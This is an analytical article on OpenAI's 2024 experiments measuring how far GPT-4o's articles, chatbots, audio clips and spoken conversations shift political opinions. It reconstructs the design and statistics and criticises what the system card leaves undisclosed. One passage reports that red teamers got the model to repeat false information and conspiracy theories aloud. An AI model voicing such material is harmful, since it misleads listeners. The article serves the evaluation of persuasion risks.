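# OpenAI's 2024 experiments on political persuasion by GPT-4o in text and voice

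## What OpenAI tested and how a persuasion experiment works

In 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, ran two experiments to measure how far its model GPT-4o could shift people's political opinions. In the text study, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots persuaded no better overall than articles by professional human writers, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. In the voice study, GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, little of either effect remained. OpenAI reported the results in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a document that describes how it tested the model for risks and what it found. OpenAI rated text persuasion marginally Medium and voice persuasion Low under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating severe risks from Low to Critical.

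### GPT-4o and its release

GPT-4o (the "o" is for "omni") is a single neural network that can take in and produce text, images and sound. ChatGPT could already talk before GPT-4o came out, but only through a chain of three models: one turned the user's speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another model read the reply out. OpenAI's release announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), reports that replies took 5.4 seconds on average when GPT-4 wrote them. The model writing the reply also received only a transcript, so it had no access to the speaker's tone, and it could not laugh, sing or express emotion. GPT-4o answers speech in about a third of a second on average, which is close to the pace of human conversation.

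OpenAI had reason to test speech separately from writing because GPT-4o's voice was fast and expressive. Before releasing the voice, it recruited more than 100 outside testers, known as red teamers, to look for harmful behaviour. They got the model to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that such material might be more persuasive when heard than when read, especially if the model was instructed to speak with emotion.

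OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with text and image input and text output only. Voice followed that summer as a limited alpha test in ChatGPT, and the system card came out on 8 August, while the alpha was still running. Most paying subscribers got the new voice mode in September. (OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though developers could still use it through the company's programming interface.)

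The persuasion rating predates the system card. A scorecard in the May announcement, dated five days before the release, already rates persuasion Medium, without separate ratings for text and voice. OpenAI doesn't say when it ran either experiment, but it must have had some persuasion results by early May. These probably came from the text study, because the system card describes the voice study's method as an update of the earlier text method.

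### From a change of opinion to an effect size

Both studies belong to a familiar type in political science, the randomized survey experiment. In its standard form it runs like this:

1. Researchers recruit participants, usually through a firm that pays people to answer surveys.
2. They ask each participant for an opinion, for example how strongly he or she supports a higher minimum wage on a scale from 0 to 100.
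3. A random draw assigns each participant to an arm. An arm is a group that receives one intervention, meaning the thing a participant reads, hears or talks to, or receives none. The arm that receives none is the control group.
4. Participants in the other arms read the article, listen to the clip or hold the conversation.
5. Everyone answers the opinion question again.
6. The researchers average the change in each arm and subtract the average change in the control group.

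An intervention can be static, like an article or an audio clip that is the same for everyone, or interactive, like a conversation that responds to what the participant says.

Random assignment lets researchers draw conclusions about cause. If people chose for themselves whether to read an article in favour of a higher minimum wage, the readers would probably already be more sympathetic to the idea, and comparing them with non-readers would mix the article's effect with their existing views. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance. The control group shows how much answers change without the intervention, since people may read some news between the two questions or think a little more about the issue the second time.

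Some researchers skip the opening question and compare only the answers at the end. This also gives a fair estimate, but a noisier one, because people's opinions differ by tens of points while a single article may move the average by only a few. However, participants who are asked first may stick to their first answer or guess what the researchers are looking for.

In symbols, let $\bar X_a$ be the average opinion in arm $a$ before the intervention and $\bar Y_a$ the average afterwards, and let $C$ be the control group. The effect size of the intervention is

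$$E_a = (\bar Y_a - \bar X_a) - (\bar Y_C - \bar X_C).$$

The relative effect is the AI's effect size divided by that of the human-made intervention:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{AI}}}{E_{\text{human}}}.$$

In an invented experiment, 1,200 participants are split into three groups of 400. Average support for a higher minimum wage starts at 50 in every group. It ends at 51 in the control group, 55 among people who read an AI's article and 56 among people who read a human writer's article. The AI's effect size is (55 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 4 points, the human writer's is 5 points, and the relative effect is 4/5, or 80%. OpenAI's percentages for voice are the same kind of ratio. Its 78% for audio clips is 6.08% divided by 7.82%, two of the effect sizes in its chart.

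An 80% like this can look firmer than it is. Suppose that the changes of individual participants have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is to say that people vary a good deal in how they react. The standard error of a difference between two arms, a measure of how far chance alone tends to throw the estimate off, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{400} + \frac{20^2}{400}} \approx 1.4 \text{ points},$$

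and the usual 95% interval reaches about 2.8 points either way. The AI's effect of 4 points therefore lies somewhere between 1.2 and 6.8, clearly above zero. But the human writer's lead of 1 point lies between −1.8 and 3.8, so this experiment could not tell whether the human or the AI was the better persuader. Halving the interval would take four times as many participants. It is quite possible, in other words, for a study to establish that an AI persuades while leaving open whether it persuades less than a person does.

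### Why there is a human baseline

Whether an effect of 4 points is large depends on the issue, the wording of the question, the length of the text and the people who took part. The human baseline is an arm with human-made content under the same conditions, so the comparison between the two arms is easier to interpret than either number by itself. The baseline also matters because political campaigns have always employed people to change minds, and a developer needs to know what those people can already do to judge what its model adds.

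The result therefore depends on which humans the AI is compared with and what they did. In the invented experiment, if a campaign advertisement had moved people by 2 points, the same AI article would have had 80% of the effect of the human article and 200% of the effect of the advertisement. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used standard campaign advertisements as the baseline in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, and found that the AI models they tested outperformed them. In its text study, OpenAI instead compared both GPT-4o's articles and its chatbots with articles by professionals, so it did not compare the chatbots with human conversation partners. In its voice study, it compared AI clips with human clips and AI conversations with human conversations.

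A relative effect also leaves out cost and scale because it compares a single exposure to each source. A model with 80% of a professional's effect could still change the amount of persuasion in a campaign if it can write to a million voters for the price of a few professional articles. A survey experiment of this type would not detect that.

### What a survey leaves out of ordinary life

Participants in these experiments agree to take part, and researchers then present them with the article or the voice, a setup called forced exposure. Outside a survey, a voter has to come across a political message, choose to open it and keep reading or listening, often with a rival message one tap away. If only one person in a hundred reads the AI article from the invented experiment, its effect of 4 points among readers becomes an average of 0.04 points across the whole audience. This assumes that those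 readers react like the survey's participants. They may well not, because people who choose to read a political article tend to be interested in politics and to have made up their minds.

For this reason, researchers usually attach a condition to such findings. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, sums up its own results by describing conversational AI as persuasive "under controlled conditions". Surveys could also understate persuasion, however. Participants read one article or have one conversation in a single sitting. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might meet the same slant many times, and a single sitting doesn't measure how that would add up.

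### The published record

OpenAI describes the two experiments in a few paragraphs and two charts. The web version of its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the voice chart's values, which are four effect sizes measured immediately after the intervention and four measured a week later. For the text study, it gives only the chart's labels (an aggregate, abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, each with liberal and conservative entries). A typeset version prints the charts as images and has the same wording on persuasion, though the two versions differ in places elsewhere.

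Several things that a reader would need in order to check or repeat the experiments are in neither version:

- The exact wording of the questions and the scale for the answers. Without these it is uncertain what an effect of 6.08% is a percentage of. It could be points on a scale, or the share of participants who changed sides.
- The prompts that told GPT-4o what to argue and how, and the version of the model. In its May announcement OpenAI reported testing GPT-4o with and without its safety measures, and using special training and prompts to bring out its abilities, but it did not specify which of this applied to persuasion.
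- The sample size of the text study. For the voice study OpenAI reports more than 3,800 participants.
- The number of participants in each arm, in either study.
- Standard errors or any other measure of uncertainty. As the invented example shows, it is impossible without them to judge whether 78% is reliably below 100%.
- The thresholds for the ratings. OpenAI calls them "pre-registered", which means that it fixed the cut-offs before it knew the results, but it does not disclose what they were.
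- The pre-registration document itself, the dated record that would let outsiders confirm the order of events.

The prose also does not mention a control group or a question about participants' opinions before the intervention. OpenAI may well have used both, since they are standard and it uses the term "opinion shift".

OpenAI has published little about its text study, the one behind the Medium rating, and has not disclosed even the number of participants. By comparison, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report in the abstract of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* that they ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues.

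Luke Hewitt, who co-authored that paper, is also one of several dozen people OpenAI lists under "System Card Contributions" for GPT-4o, though it doesn't say what he worked on. He studies what changes people's beliefs, using randomized trials among other methods, according to *Luke Hewitt*, a staff profile from the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society. His doctoral thesis included what was then the largest meta-analysis of randomized trials of political advertisements. OpenAI names Tejal Patwardhan as lead for its Preparedness work as a whole, but does not identify who designed or ran the persuasion experiments.

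## The text experiment: AI articles and chatbots against professional writing

OpenAI describes the text experiment in three sentences and a bar chart. It reports that GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were not more persuasive overall than the professionals' articles, but that they "exceeded the human interventions in three instances out of twelve".

Interpreting this result depends on which twelve comparisons OpenAI counted and what it meant by "exceeded". The chart's labels largely identify the comparisons, but the meaning of "exceeded" remains unclear. On one meaning, the result slightly favours the human writers, while on the other it is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o beat them in some comparisons.

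### The design behind the chart

The chart's title is "Effect sizes of text interventions on hypothetical political topic opinions". Each of the three issues, and the aggregate, has three labels that read "Liberal" and three that read "Conservative". This description relies on the labels because values for the bars are unavailable.

There are three bars on each side, presumably one for each of the three interventions OpenAI names: a professional's article, a GPT-4o article and a GPT-4o chatbot. Another chart in the same system card supports this. It shows a test of whether GPT-4o helps people answer questions about biological threats, and for each stage of making such a threat it has three labels reading "Expert" and three reading "Novice". For that test, OpenAI does say what the three arms were: help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version of GPT-4o.

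The labels "Liberal" and "Conservative" are more ambiguous. They could refer to the side an article took, so that a liberal article argued for a higher minimum wage and a conservative one against it, or to the participants' politics, much as "Expert" and "Novice" refer to participants in the biology chart. The first reading seems more likely, because the chart has no other label for the article's side, and an effect on "abortion opinion" is hard to interpret without knowing which side the article took. The number of comparisons is the same under either reading.

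On this reconstruction, OpenAI randomly assigned each participant an article by a professional, an article by GPT-4o or a conversation with a GPT-4o chatbot, arguing the liberal or the conservative side of one of the three issues, for a total of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. OpenAI does not say whether a participant dealt with one issue or all three, how long the articles were, or how long people talked to the chatbot. It also doesn't explain "hypothetical", which may mean that participants stated how they would vote on an imagined proposal.

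For comparison, Robb Willer, Jan Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans, according to the Stanford Department of Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. They measured participants' support for a policy before and after a short message, and compared the results with those of control groups that read a neutral text on something else.

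OpenAI's silence about a control group matters less than it seems to, because the comparison between AI and human doesn't need one. If $\Delta_a$ is the average change of opinion in arm $a$ and $\Delta_C$ the change in the control group, then

$$E_{\text{AI}} - E_{\text{human}} = (\Delta_{\text{AI}} - \Delta_C) - (\Delta_{\text{human}} - \Delta_C) = \Delta_{\text{AI}} - \Delta_{\text{human}}.$$

Counting how often the AI did better doesn't require a control group, because the control group's result cancels out of the comparison. A control group would be needed to calculate a relative effect such as "80% of the human effect".

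### Where the twelve comes from

OpenAI does not list its twelve instances. The likeliest source is

$$3 \text{ issues} \times 2 \text{ directions} \times 2 \text{ AI formats} = 12,$$

with each GPT-4o article and each GPT-4o chatbot compared against the human article on the same issue and the same side. This is an inference from the labels, but the alternatives fit worse. If OpenAI had counted the aggregate as a fourth issue, there would be sixteen comparisons. Four groups times three interventions also makes twelve, but one of those interventions is the human article, which cannot exceed itself.

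It follows that there were only six human results for twelve AI results, so that each human result served in two comparisons.

OpenAI also doesn't identify in the text which three comparisons GPT-4o won, and the same count could describe quite different findings. If all three involved chatbots, the chatbots won half of their six comparisons and the articles won none, which would suggest that GPT-4o's advantage came from conversation rather than writing. If all three concerned immigration, GPT-4o won three of the four comparisons on that issue, and it would be worth asking what was wrong with the human articles on it.

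### What three out of twelve could mean

Suppose first that "exceeded" means only that the AI's average effect was higher, by however little. If GPT-4o and the professionals were equally persuasive, each comparison would be a coin toss, and GPT-4o should win about six. Treating the comparisons as independent, the probability that it wins three or fewer is

$$P(X \le 3) = \frac{\binom{12}{0}+\binom{12}{1}+\binom{12}{2}+\binom{12}{3}}{2^{12}} = \frac{1+12+66+220}{4096} = \frac{299}{4096} \approx 7\%.$$

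On this meaning, three wins is a poor score, and it is weak evidence that the human articles were better.

Now suppose that "exceeded" means statistically significant at the one-sided 5% level, which is to say that GPT-4o's lead was so large that chance would produce one like it only once in twenty comparisons between equals. Then equality would give 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 wins on average, and the probability of three or more is

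$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{12}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{12-k} \approx 1 - (0.540 + 0.341 + 0.099) = 2\%.$$

Here three wins is a high score, and chance is a poor explanation for it. GPT-4o probably did persuade better than the professionals somewhere, even though it didn't do so overall. (With a stricter two-sided test the probability falls to about 0.3%.)

Both calculations assume that the comparisons are independent. They are not if the GPT-4o article and the chatbot are compared with the same human article, because a weak human article makes both more likely to win. To adjust the first calculation, suppose that the three interventions on one side of an issue are equally persuasive and have arms of equal size. The human article is then equally likely to come out lowest, in the middle or highest, so GPT-4o wins two, one or none of its two comparisons with probability 1/3 each. Over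 six such sets there are $3^6 = 729$ equally likely patterns, and 78 of them give GPT-4o three wins or fewer. The 7% becomes 78/729, or about 11%. A corresponding adjustment to the other calculation raises 2% to about 3%.

| If "exceeded" means | Expected AI wins between equals | Chance of the result, if independent | Chance with shared human articles | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a higher average | 6 | 7% (three or fewer) | 11% | the human writers, weakly |
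| a significantly higher average (one-sided, 5%) | 0.6 | 2% (three or more) | 3% | GPT-4o, in some comparisons |

The comparisons may also be linked in other ways. If the same people answered questions on all three issues, for instance, a group that happened to be easily persuaded would affect several results at once. Nobody outside OpenAI can adjust for that without knowing the design.

OpenAI does not say which meaning it intended. The risk rating is weak evidence that it meant statistical significance, since three higher averages out of twelve would be an odd reason to raise the rating. The evidence is weak because the threshold may have depended on how far GPT-4o moved people's opinions rather than on whether it outperformed the professional writing.

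If OpenAI did mean higher averages, three wins is also close to what a small human lead would produce. Suppose that the text study was as large as the voice study, with 3,800 participants spread evenly over the 18 combinations, or about 211 in each. With the standard deviation of 20 points from the earlier invented experiment, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

$$20\sqrt{\frac{2}{211}} \approx 1.9 \text{ points}.$$

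If the human articles were better by 1 point in every comparison, GPT-4o would still come out ahead by chance about 30% of the time, or in 3.6 of twelve comparisons on average. These inputs are invented, but the example shows that a count of wins is weak evidence when each comparison is noisy. A table of the twelve differences with their standard errors would have given readers much more information in about the same space.

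If OpenAI meant significant leads, readers also need to know how often the human articles led significantly, which is not reported. Three significant leads for GPT-4o and none for the professionals, with nine ties, would be a modest win for the AI. Three for each would be a draw, and would suggest that the issue or the individual article mattered more than who wrote it. Either result is compatible with the statement that GPT-4o was "not more persuasive" in aggregate. That phrase is also vague, because GPT-4o's average could have been clearly below the human average, about equal to it, or somewhat above it in a study too small to be sure.

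### A chatbot against an article

Half of the twelve comparisons, if the reconstruction is right, set a GPT-4o chatbot against a human article. These interventions differ in two ways at once: in who (or what) makes the argument, and in whether the participant can answer back. The difference between their effects splits into two parts:

$$E_{\text{AI chat}} - E_{\text{human article}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{AI chat}} - E_{\text{AI article}})}_{\text{conversation vs. article}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{AI article}} - E_{\text{human article}})}_{\text{AI vs. human}}$$

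A chatbot can address a particular reader's objection, while someone writing an article has to guess at it. A conversation may also hold people's attention better, since they have to type something to keep it going. So a chatbot could beat a professional's article even if GPT-4o were the weaker persuader, because conversation is the stronger format. OpenAI would have needed a fourth intervention, a typed conversation with a human, to find out whether GPT-4o argues better than a person in conversation.

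Conversation may be much more persuasive than static text. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 points further in conversation than with a static 200-word message it wrote, an advantage of 41%. If the same advantage held in OpenAI's experiment, GPT-4o's chatbots would be as persuasive as the human articles if its own articles were only 71% as persuasive, because 0.71 × 1.41 ≈ 1. The advantage may well have been smaller there, since a professional article is probably longer than 200 words and has room to answer the usual objections.

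The mismatch therefore makes any chatbot wins among the three weaker evidence of skill. It also makes the aggregate result more interesting, because the chatbots apparently had the better format and still did not lift GPT-4o above the professionals overall. Perhaps the conversations were short, participants wandered off the subject, or the prompt was not very good. If OpenAI pooled the two formats when it wrote "in aggregate", the chatbots may have beaten the human articles while weaker AI articles pulled the average down. The labels in the aggregate group suggest that the chart keeps the formats separate, but the sentence about the result does not distinguish them.

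OpenAI's choice of an article as the baseline is reasonable for a campaign's purposes. A campaign that wants to change minds in writing can commission an article or run a chatbot, but it can hardly pay someone to type back and forth with every voter. However, comparing a chatbot with an article doesn't show whether the AI or a person argues better.

The comparison of articles with articles does not have this problem, and the closest published parallel gave a similar result. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that messages by the older GPT-4 rivalled those of human persuasion experts and were more persuasive on some issues.

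### How many articles, and on what

OpenAI reports neither how many articles it used nor who the professionals were. Both could change the result.

An experiment with one human article and one AI article on each side of an issue measures the persuasiveness of those two texts. Whether it says anything about professional writers and GPT-4o in general depends on how much articles vary. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of individual changes of opinion, $n$ the number of participants in an arm, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true effects of different articles from the same source, and $k$ the number of articles in the arm. The variance of the difference between two arms is roughly

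$$2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\tau^2}{k}\right).$$

Adding participants shrinks only the first term. If articles from the same source typically differ by 1.5 points in their effect ($\tau = 1.5$) and each arm has a single article, the standard error cannot fall below $\sqrt{2} \times 1.5 \approx 2.1$ points, however many people read them. A significant win for GPT-4o could then reflect a real difference between the two articles, but only because GPT-4o happened to produce a good one on immigration or the professional happened to write a dull one.

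Researchers deal with this by testing many texts. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* tested 720 messages by 24 models on ten US political issues, or three messages per model and issue, in a randomized experiment with 25,982 participants. OpenAI's experiment covered only three issues and may have used as few as one text per arm.

"Professional" would cover a newspaper columnist, a speechwriter and an advertising copywriter. The comparison also depends on whether they wrote for the experiment. A columnist writes partly to interest people who already agree, while someone who has seen the survey question can aim every paragraph at it. If OpenAI took existing articles from the press and instructed GPT-4o to change readers' minds on a specific question, GPT-4o had an easier task. If it gave the professionals and GPT-4o the same brief,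 the baseline was demanding.

The choice of issues probably made it harder to detect a difference between human and AI content, whichever was more persuasive. Abortion, the minimum wage and immigration are among the most familiar disputes in American politics, and many participants will have already heard the main arguments and settled on a view. Those who already answer at one end of the scale can't move any further in that direction. This shrinks the effects of both human and AI content without reducing the noise to match. If a human article would move people by 5 points on a less familiar issue and an AI article by 4, and both effects are halved on abortion, the difference drops from 1 point to half a point. Detecting it with the same confidence then takes four times as many participants.

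These issues are still worth testing because elections depend on them. A model that could change minds only about obscure regulations would be less worrying. But results from three familiar disputes are of little use for predicting how GPT-4o would do on a new controversy, where people have not yet made up their minds and the first articulate argument they read or hear might influence them more.

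### Which GPT-4o did the persuading

OpenAI trains its public models to refuse some requests and to handle contested subjects with care. This training could cause a test to understate how persuasive a model can be. A model that keeps acknowledging the other side writes a fairer article about abortion, but perhaps a less persuasive one. Researchers who want to measure what the model is capable of would try to remove that restraint first.

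In the system card, OpenAI says it used special training "where relevant". For the biology test, it says that one arm used a specially trained version that would answer dangerous questions without refusing. The paragraphs on persuasion contain no such statement. The ordinary model may have written the articles, or OpenAI may just have left the detail out. OpenAI describes the persuasion rating as "before mitigations", meaning that it applies to the model without its safeguards, which suggests that OpenAI at least meant to measure a less restrained GPT-4o.

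The timing is just as uncertain. OpenAI tested the model throughout its development and again in a final round before launch, so the articles could have come from an early version or from one close to the public release.

For the articles, the exact version of GPT-4o may not matter much. In the experiment with 24 models, the largest models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller, and the link between size and persuasiveness was not significant after the researchers controlled for whether a message was coherent and on topic. This finding is about size, not training, but it suggests that once a model can write a sound article on the assigned side, further improvements make a single static text little more persuasive. Any version of GPT-4o that didn't refuse or hedge could write such an article. A chatbot can fail in more ways because it has to keep arguing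 its side over several replies while the participant objects or changes the subject. If OpenAI used the ordinary model, any underestimate of GPT-4o's persuasiveness is most likely in the chatbot results.

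## The voice experiment: audio clips and spoken conversations against human speakers

In the voice experiment, human speakers shifted participants' opinions more than GPT-4o did, by 1.7 points with recorded clips and 3.1 points with conversations. OpenAI concludes more cautiously that GPT-4o's voice was "not more persuasive than a human", which would also be true if the two were equally persuasive. OpenAI published no measure of how precise the estimates are, so readers can't tell whether the data support the stronger claim that GPT-4o was less persuasive.

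### From issues to parties

For the voice study, OpenAI measured "hypothetical party preferences" instead of views on the text study's three issues. It surveyed participants again a week later, when little of the effect remained. OpenAI doesn't explain why it changed the outcome measure. Perhaps it wanted something closer to what decides an election. A single question about parties also has a statistical advantage, because it allows much larger groups than the text study, which probably split its participants among 18 combinations of issue, side and intervention.

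OpenAI doesn't quote the question, so it is unclear what "hypothetical" means. Participants may have said how they would vote in an imagined election, or which party they would support if the real election took place that day. They are less likely to have reported their party identification, the lasting sense of being a Democrat or a Republican, because persuasion hardly affects it. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025), in *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, confirmed with survey and field experiments that typical campaign messages don't change it. They then asked participants to imagine what their partisanship would be after extraordinary events, such as one party causing an economic collapse. Twelve percent of partisans imagined switching when the scenario favoured the other party.

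The effects OpenAI measured range from about 6% to 9%. If these were shares of people who changed their party identification, one clip or conversation would have changed it at least about half as much as an imagined economic collapse. That is hard to believe, so OpenAI probably asked a question on which people change their answers more easily.

### Only states with safe Senate races

More than 3,800 people took part, all from US states with safe Senate races. OpenAI counted a race as safe if the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball all rated it "Likely", "Solid" or "Safe" for one party. These three are known for rating races rather than running polls, though OpenAI calls them polling institutions.

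The restriction protects the election, because participants could vote in November 2024 and some might have voted differently because of what they heard. The risk would have been small in any case. If every participant received the most effective intervention, all the speakers favoured the same party, and 8.85% of participants voted differently as a result, that would be 3,800 × 0.0885 ≈ 336 votes, spread over many states. So few votes would not decide a race that three forecasters call safe, though they could conceivably matter in a very close one.

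However, the rule covers only the Senate. California and New York had safe Senate races in 2024 but several close races for the House of Representatives. OpenAI also doesn't say how it treated states without a Senate election that year, such as the presidential battlegrounds Georgia and North Carolina. Its wording suggests that it left such states out.

The restriction excluded voters in states like Ohio and Montana, which had competitive Senate races. Campaigns most want to persuade these voters. They might be harder to persuade than the participants were, because they had already seen months of advertising, or easier, if more of them were undecided. The comparison between AI and human speakers is less affected, since OpenAI drew the participants for both from the same states. It would mislead only if voters in competitive states differ from the participants in how they respond to an AI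 compared with a person.

### The four interventions and their effects

Participants either listened to a recorded clip or had a conversation of several turns, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human.

| | GPT-4o | Human | GPT-4o relative to human | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | 78% | 1.74 |
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 65% | 3.11 |
| Added by conversation | −0.34 | +1.03 | | |

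The web version of the chart lists the four immediate effects in a row (5.74%, 8.85%, 6.08%, 7.82%), without labels for the interventions. I matched them using the relative effects that OpenAI reports, 65% for conversations and 78% for clips. Of the six possible pairs, only 5.74/8.85 gives 65% and only 6.08/7.82 gives 78%. The values for a week later appear in the same order. OpenAI's text identifies two of these, for AI conversations and AI clips, and their positions fit this matching.

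Conversation added about one point to the human speakers' effect and nothing to GPT-4o's. This is surprising because *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in typed conversation than in a static message. The same advantage here would have raised GPT-4o's effect from 6.08% to about 8.6%, almost level with the human conversations. The clips may have been long enough to make the whole case, which a 200-word message can't do, or participants may have talked about other things for much of the conversation. GPT-4o's deference may also have contributed, since a person trying to persuade someone can ask to finish the point. OpenAI describes its models as deferential because users can interrupt them and take over at any time, which it notes would go against the norms of human conversation.

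OpenAI calls the AI recordings "GPT‑4o voiced audio clips", so it is unclear who wrote the words. If GPT‑4o and the human speaker read the same script, the 78% reflects differences in voice and delivery. If they read different scripts, it also reflects the writing, and a weak script could have made a good voice look unpersuasive. The difference matters for later models because a developer can improve the script without changing the voice.

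Whether there was a control group also matters more here than in the text study. If all participants drifted 2 points in the favoured direction for reasons unrelated to the interventions, and OpenAI did not subtract this drift, the true relative effect of AI conversations would be (5.74 − 2)/(8.85 − 2) = 55%, not 65%. The human lead of 3.1 points would stay the same.

Nor does OpenAI define the unit behind the percent sign. An effect of 8.85% could mean any of the following:

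- Participants moved by an average of 8.85 points on a scale from 0 to 100, which could happen without anyone changing sides.
- The share of participants who preferred the favoured party rose by 8.85 percentage points. In an arm of 760 people, that would be about 67 more people than without the intervention.
- Support rose by 8.85% of its starting level, for example from 50 to 54.4.

The relative effects are the same under the first two readings, and also under the third if all arms started from the same level. The unit matters when comparing the effects with those of another study or estimating how many votes are at stake.

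### How precise the results could be

Without standard errors from OpenAI, the best one can do is to work out what a study of this size could plausibly detect. Assume that there were five equal arms of 760 people, four with an intervention and one control group, and that participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100 on which their preferences had a standard deviation of 30 points. Only the total of 3,800 comes from OpenAI. If the analysis uses just the answers given after the intervention, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

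$$30\sqrt{\frac{2}{760}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

If participants also answered beforehand, the analysis can adjust for that earlier answer. Party preferences are stable, so the two answers should be closely correlated, say at 0.9. The adjustment then removes 81% of the variance, and the standard error falls to

$$30\sqrt{\frac{2}{760}} \times \sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.7 \text{ points}.$$

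The table shows OpenAI's results using both standard errors. The intervals for the relative effects account for the control group shared by the AI and human effects.

| | Estimate | 95% interval, no earlier answer | 95% interval, with earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lead in conversations | 3.1 points | 0.1 to 6.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Human lead in clips | 1.7 points | −1.3 to 4.8 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
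| Relative effect of AI conversations | 65% | 35% to 99% | 52% to 78% |
| Relative effect of AI clips | 78% | 44% to 121% | 63% to 94% |

On these assumptions, if OpenAI adjusted for an earlier answer, the human speakers' lead is clear in conversations and reliable in clips. Without that adjustment, their lead in conversations is only just distinguishable from zero, and their lead in clips is not reliable. GPT-4o's effects are well above zero either way, so there is little doubt that its voice persuaded people. OpenAI's cautious wording would fit a study in which at least one of the human leads was not statistically significant, but OpenAI may have chosen that wording because it was concerned with whether GPT-4o was *more* persuasive.

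The difference between 65% in conversations and 78% in clips is less certain still. The human lead over GPT-4o grows by only 1.4 points from clips to conversations. That comparison involves four arms, and its standard error is about 2.2 points without adjusting for an earlier answer and 0.9 with the adjustment, so chance could easily produce such a difference. Chance could also explain why GPT-4o showed no advantage in conversation if OpenAI had no earlier answer to adjust for, because the interval would then include an advantage of 2.5 points, or 41%, which it would exclude with the adjustment.

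The estimates would be less precise if participants simply chose between two parties. When opinion is evenly divided, a yes-or-no answer has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and without an earlier answer to adjust for, the standard error rises to 2.6 points. A lead of 3.1 points could then easily arise by chance.

Dropouts can also bias the comparison, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. GPT-4o can start a conversation whenever a participant is ready, but a human partner has to be available, and some participants may not want to discuss politics with a stranger. If the less agreeable participants left before the human conversation and OpenAI analysed only those who stayed, the human speakers would look more persuasive than they were. Researchers usually check for this by reporting how many people left each arm, but OpenAI doesn't give those figures.

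### The human speakers

OpenAI describes the partner in the human conversations only as "another human", who could have been a professional campaigner, an employee, or another survey participant. It gives no more detail about the people who recorded the clips.

The meaning of the 65% depends on who the human speakers were. If they were ordinary survey participants, GPT-4o was a rather poor persuader, with about two thirds of the effect of people who had no particular skill. If they were experienced canvassers, the same result is impressive for a model that costs very little to run. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. OpenAI reports a single human effect for conversations and doesn't indicate where its speakers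 would fall in that range.

A human speaker's motive matters as well as their skill. Speakers paid a flat fee per conversation have little reason to press a reluctant participant, while committed party volunteers or speakers who could earn a bonus have more reason to. A script could give an inexperienced speaker better arguments, but someone who sticks to it closely can't respond to what the participant says, which makes the conversation more like a clip. Human speakers' small gain from conversation, about one point, could be because they followed a script or did not try very hard, but it could also be sampling error.

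The number of speakers affects how far the result generalizes, as does the number of articles in the text study. At ten minutes each, 760 conversations come to 127 hours, so OpenAI may have relied on a small team. If it employed ten people who each held 76 conversations, and the true effects of different speakers have a standard deviation of 2 points, this would add $2^2/10 = 0.4$ to the variance of the human average and raise the standard error from 0.7 to about 0.9. The human lead in conversations would still be clear, at 1.3 to 4.9 points. But if one person recorded all the human clips, a lead of 1.7 points might reflect only that person's talent.

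OpenAI doesn't report which AI voice participants heard. ChatGPT's voice mode uses a few preset voices that OpenAI made with actors. Whether the voice was male or female probably made little difference. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes an experiment in which 4,300 people talked on the phone with AI agents that tried to change their views on a political topic. The agents all had the same prompt and a randomly chosen male- or female-sounding voice, and the voice's gender had no overall effect on persuasion.

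Emotional delivery, which worried the red teamers, may be more important. OpenAI cites the persuasion study in response, but doesn't say whether it instructed GPT-4o to speak with emotion in that study. If the clips used an assistant's even, friendly tone, the results don't resolve the red teamers' concern.

### Whether participants knew they were hearing an AI

OpenAI doesn't report what it told participants about the speaker, so they may or may not have known from the start that they would hear an AI. GPT-4o's quick replies and natural intonation could have fooled some of them, at least in a short clip.

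If participants knew they were listening to an AI, that knowledge may explain part of the human speakers' lead. People may give less weight to a political argument from a machine, or feel less social pressure to agree with it, even when the words and voice are just as good. The 65% figure would then apply to GPT-4o when it is openly artificial, as it is in ChatGPT, and could understate the effect of the same voice when someone passes it off as a human caller.

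If participants didn't know they were hearing an AI, the relative effects are closer to a comparison of arguments and delivery alone, though those who noticed something artificial may have felt deceived and resisted. Two more arms could have separated these possibilities by using the same AI clip and conversation with a different introduction. They would have been worth the expense in a risk assessment, because people who use AI for covert political influence are unlikely to disclose it.

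### Persuading voters in an election year

OpenAI published the results three months before the 2024 presidential and congressional elections, so it was trying to shift people's party preferences during the campaign or shortly before it. Switching the measured outcome from views on issues to party preferences made this more sensitive, because someone who comes to favour a higher minimum wage may still vote as before, while someone whose party preference changes is more likely to vote differently. The experiment would have been less likely to affect real votes if "hypothetical" meant an invented election with invented candidates, but OpenAI doesn't say that it did.

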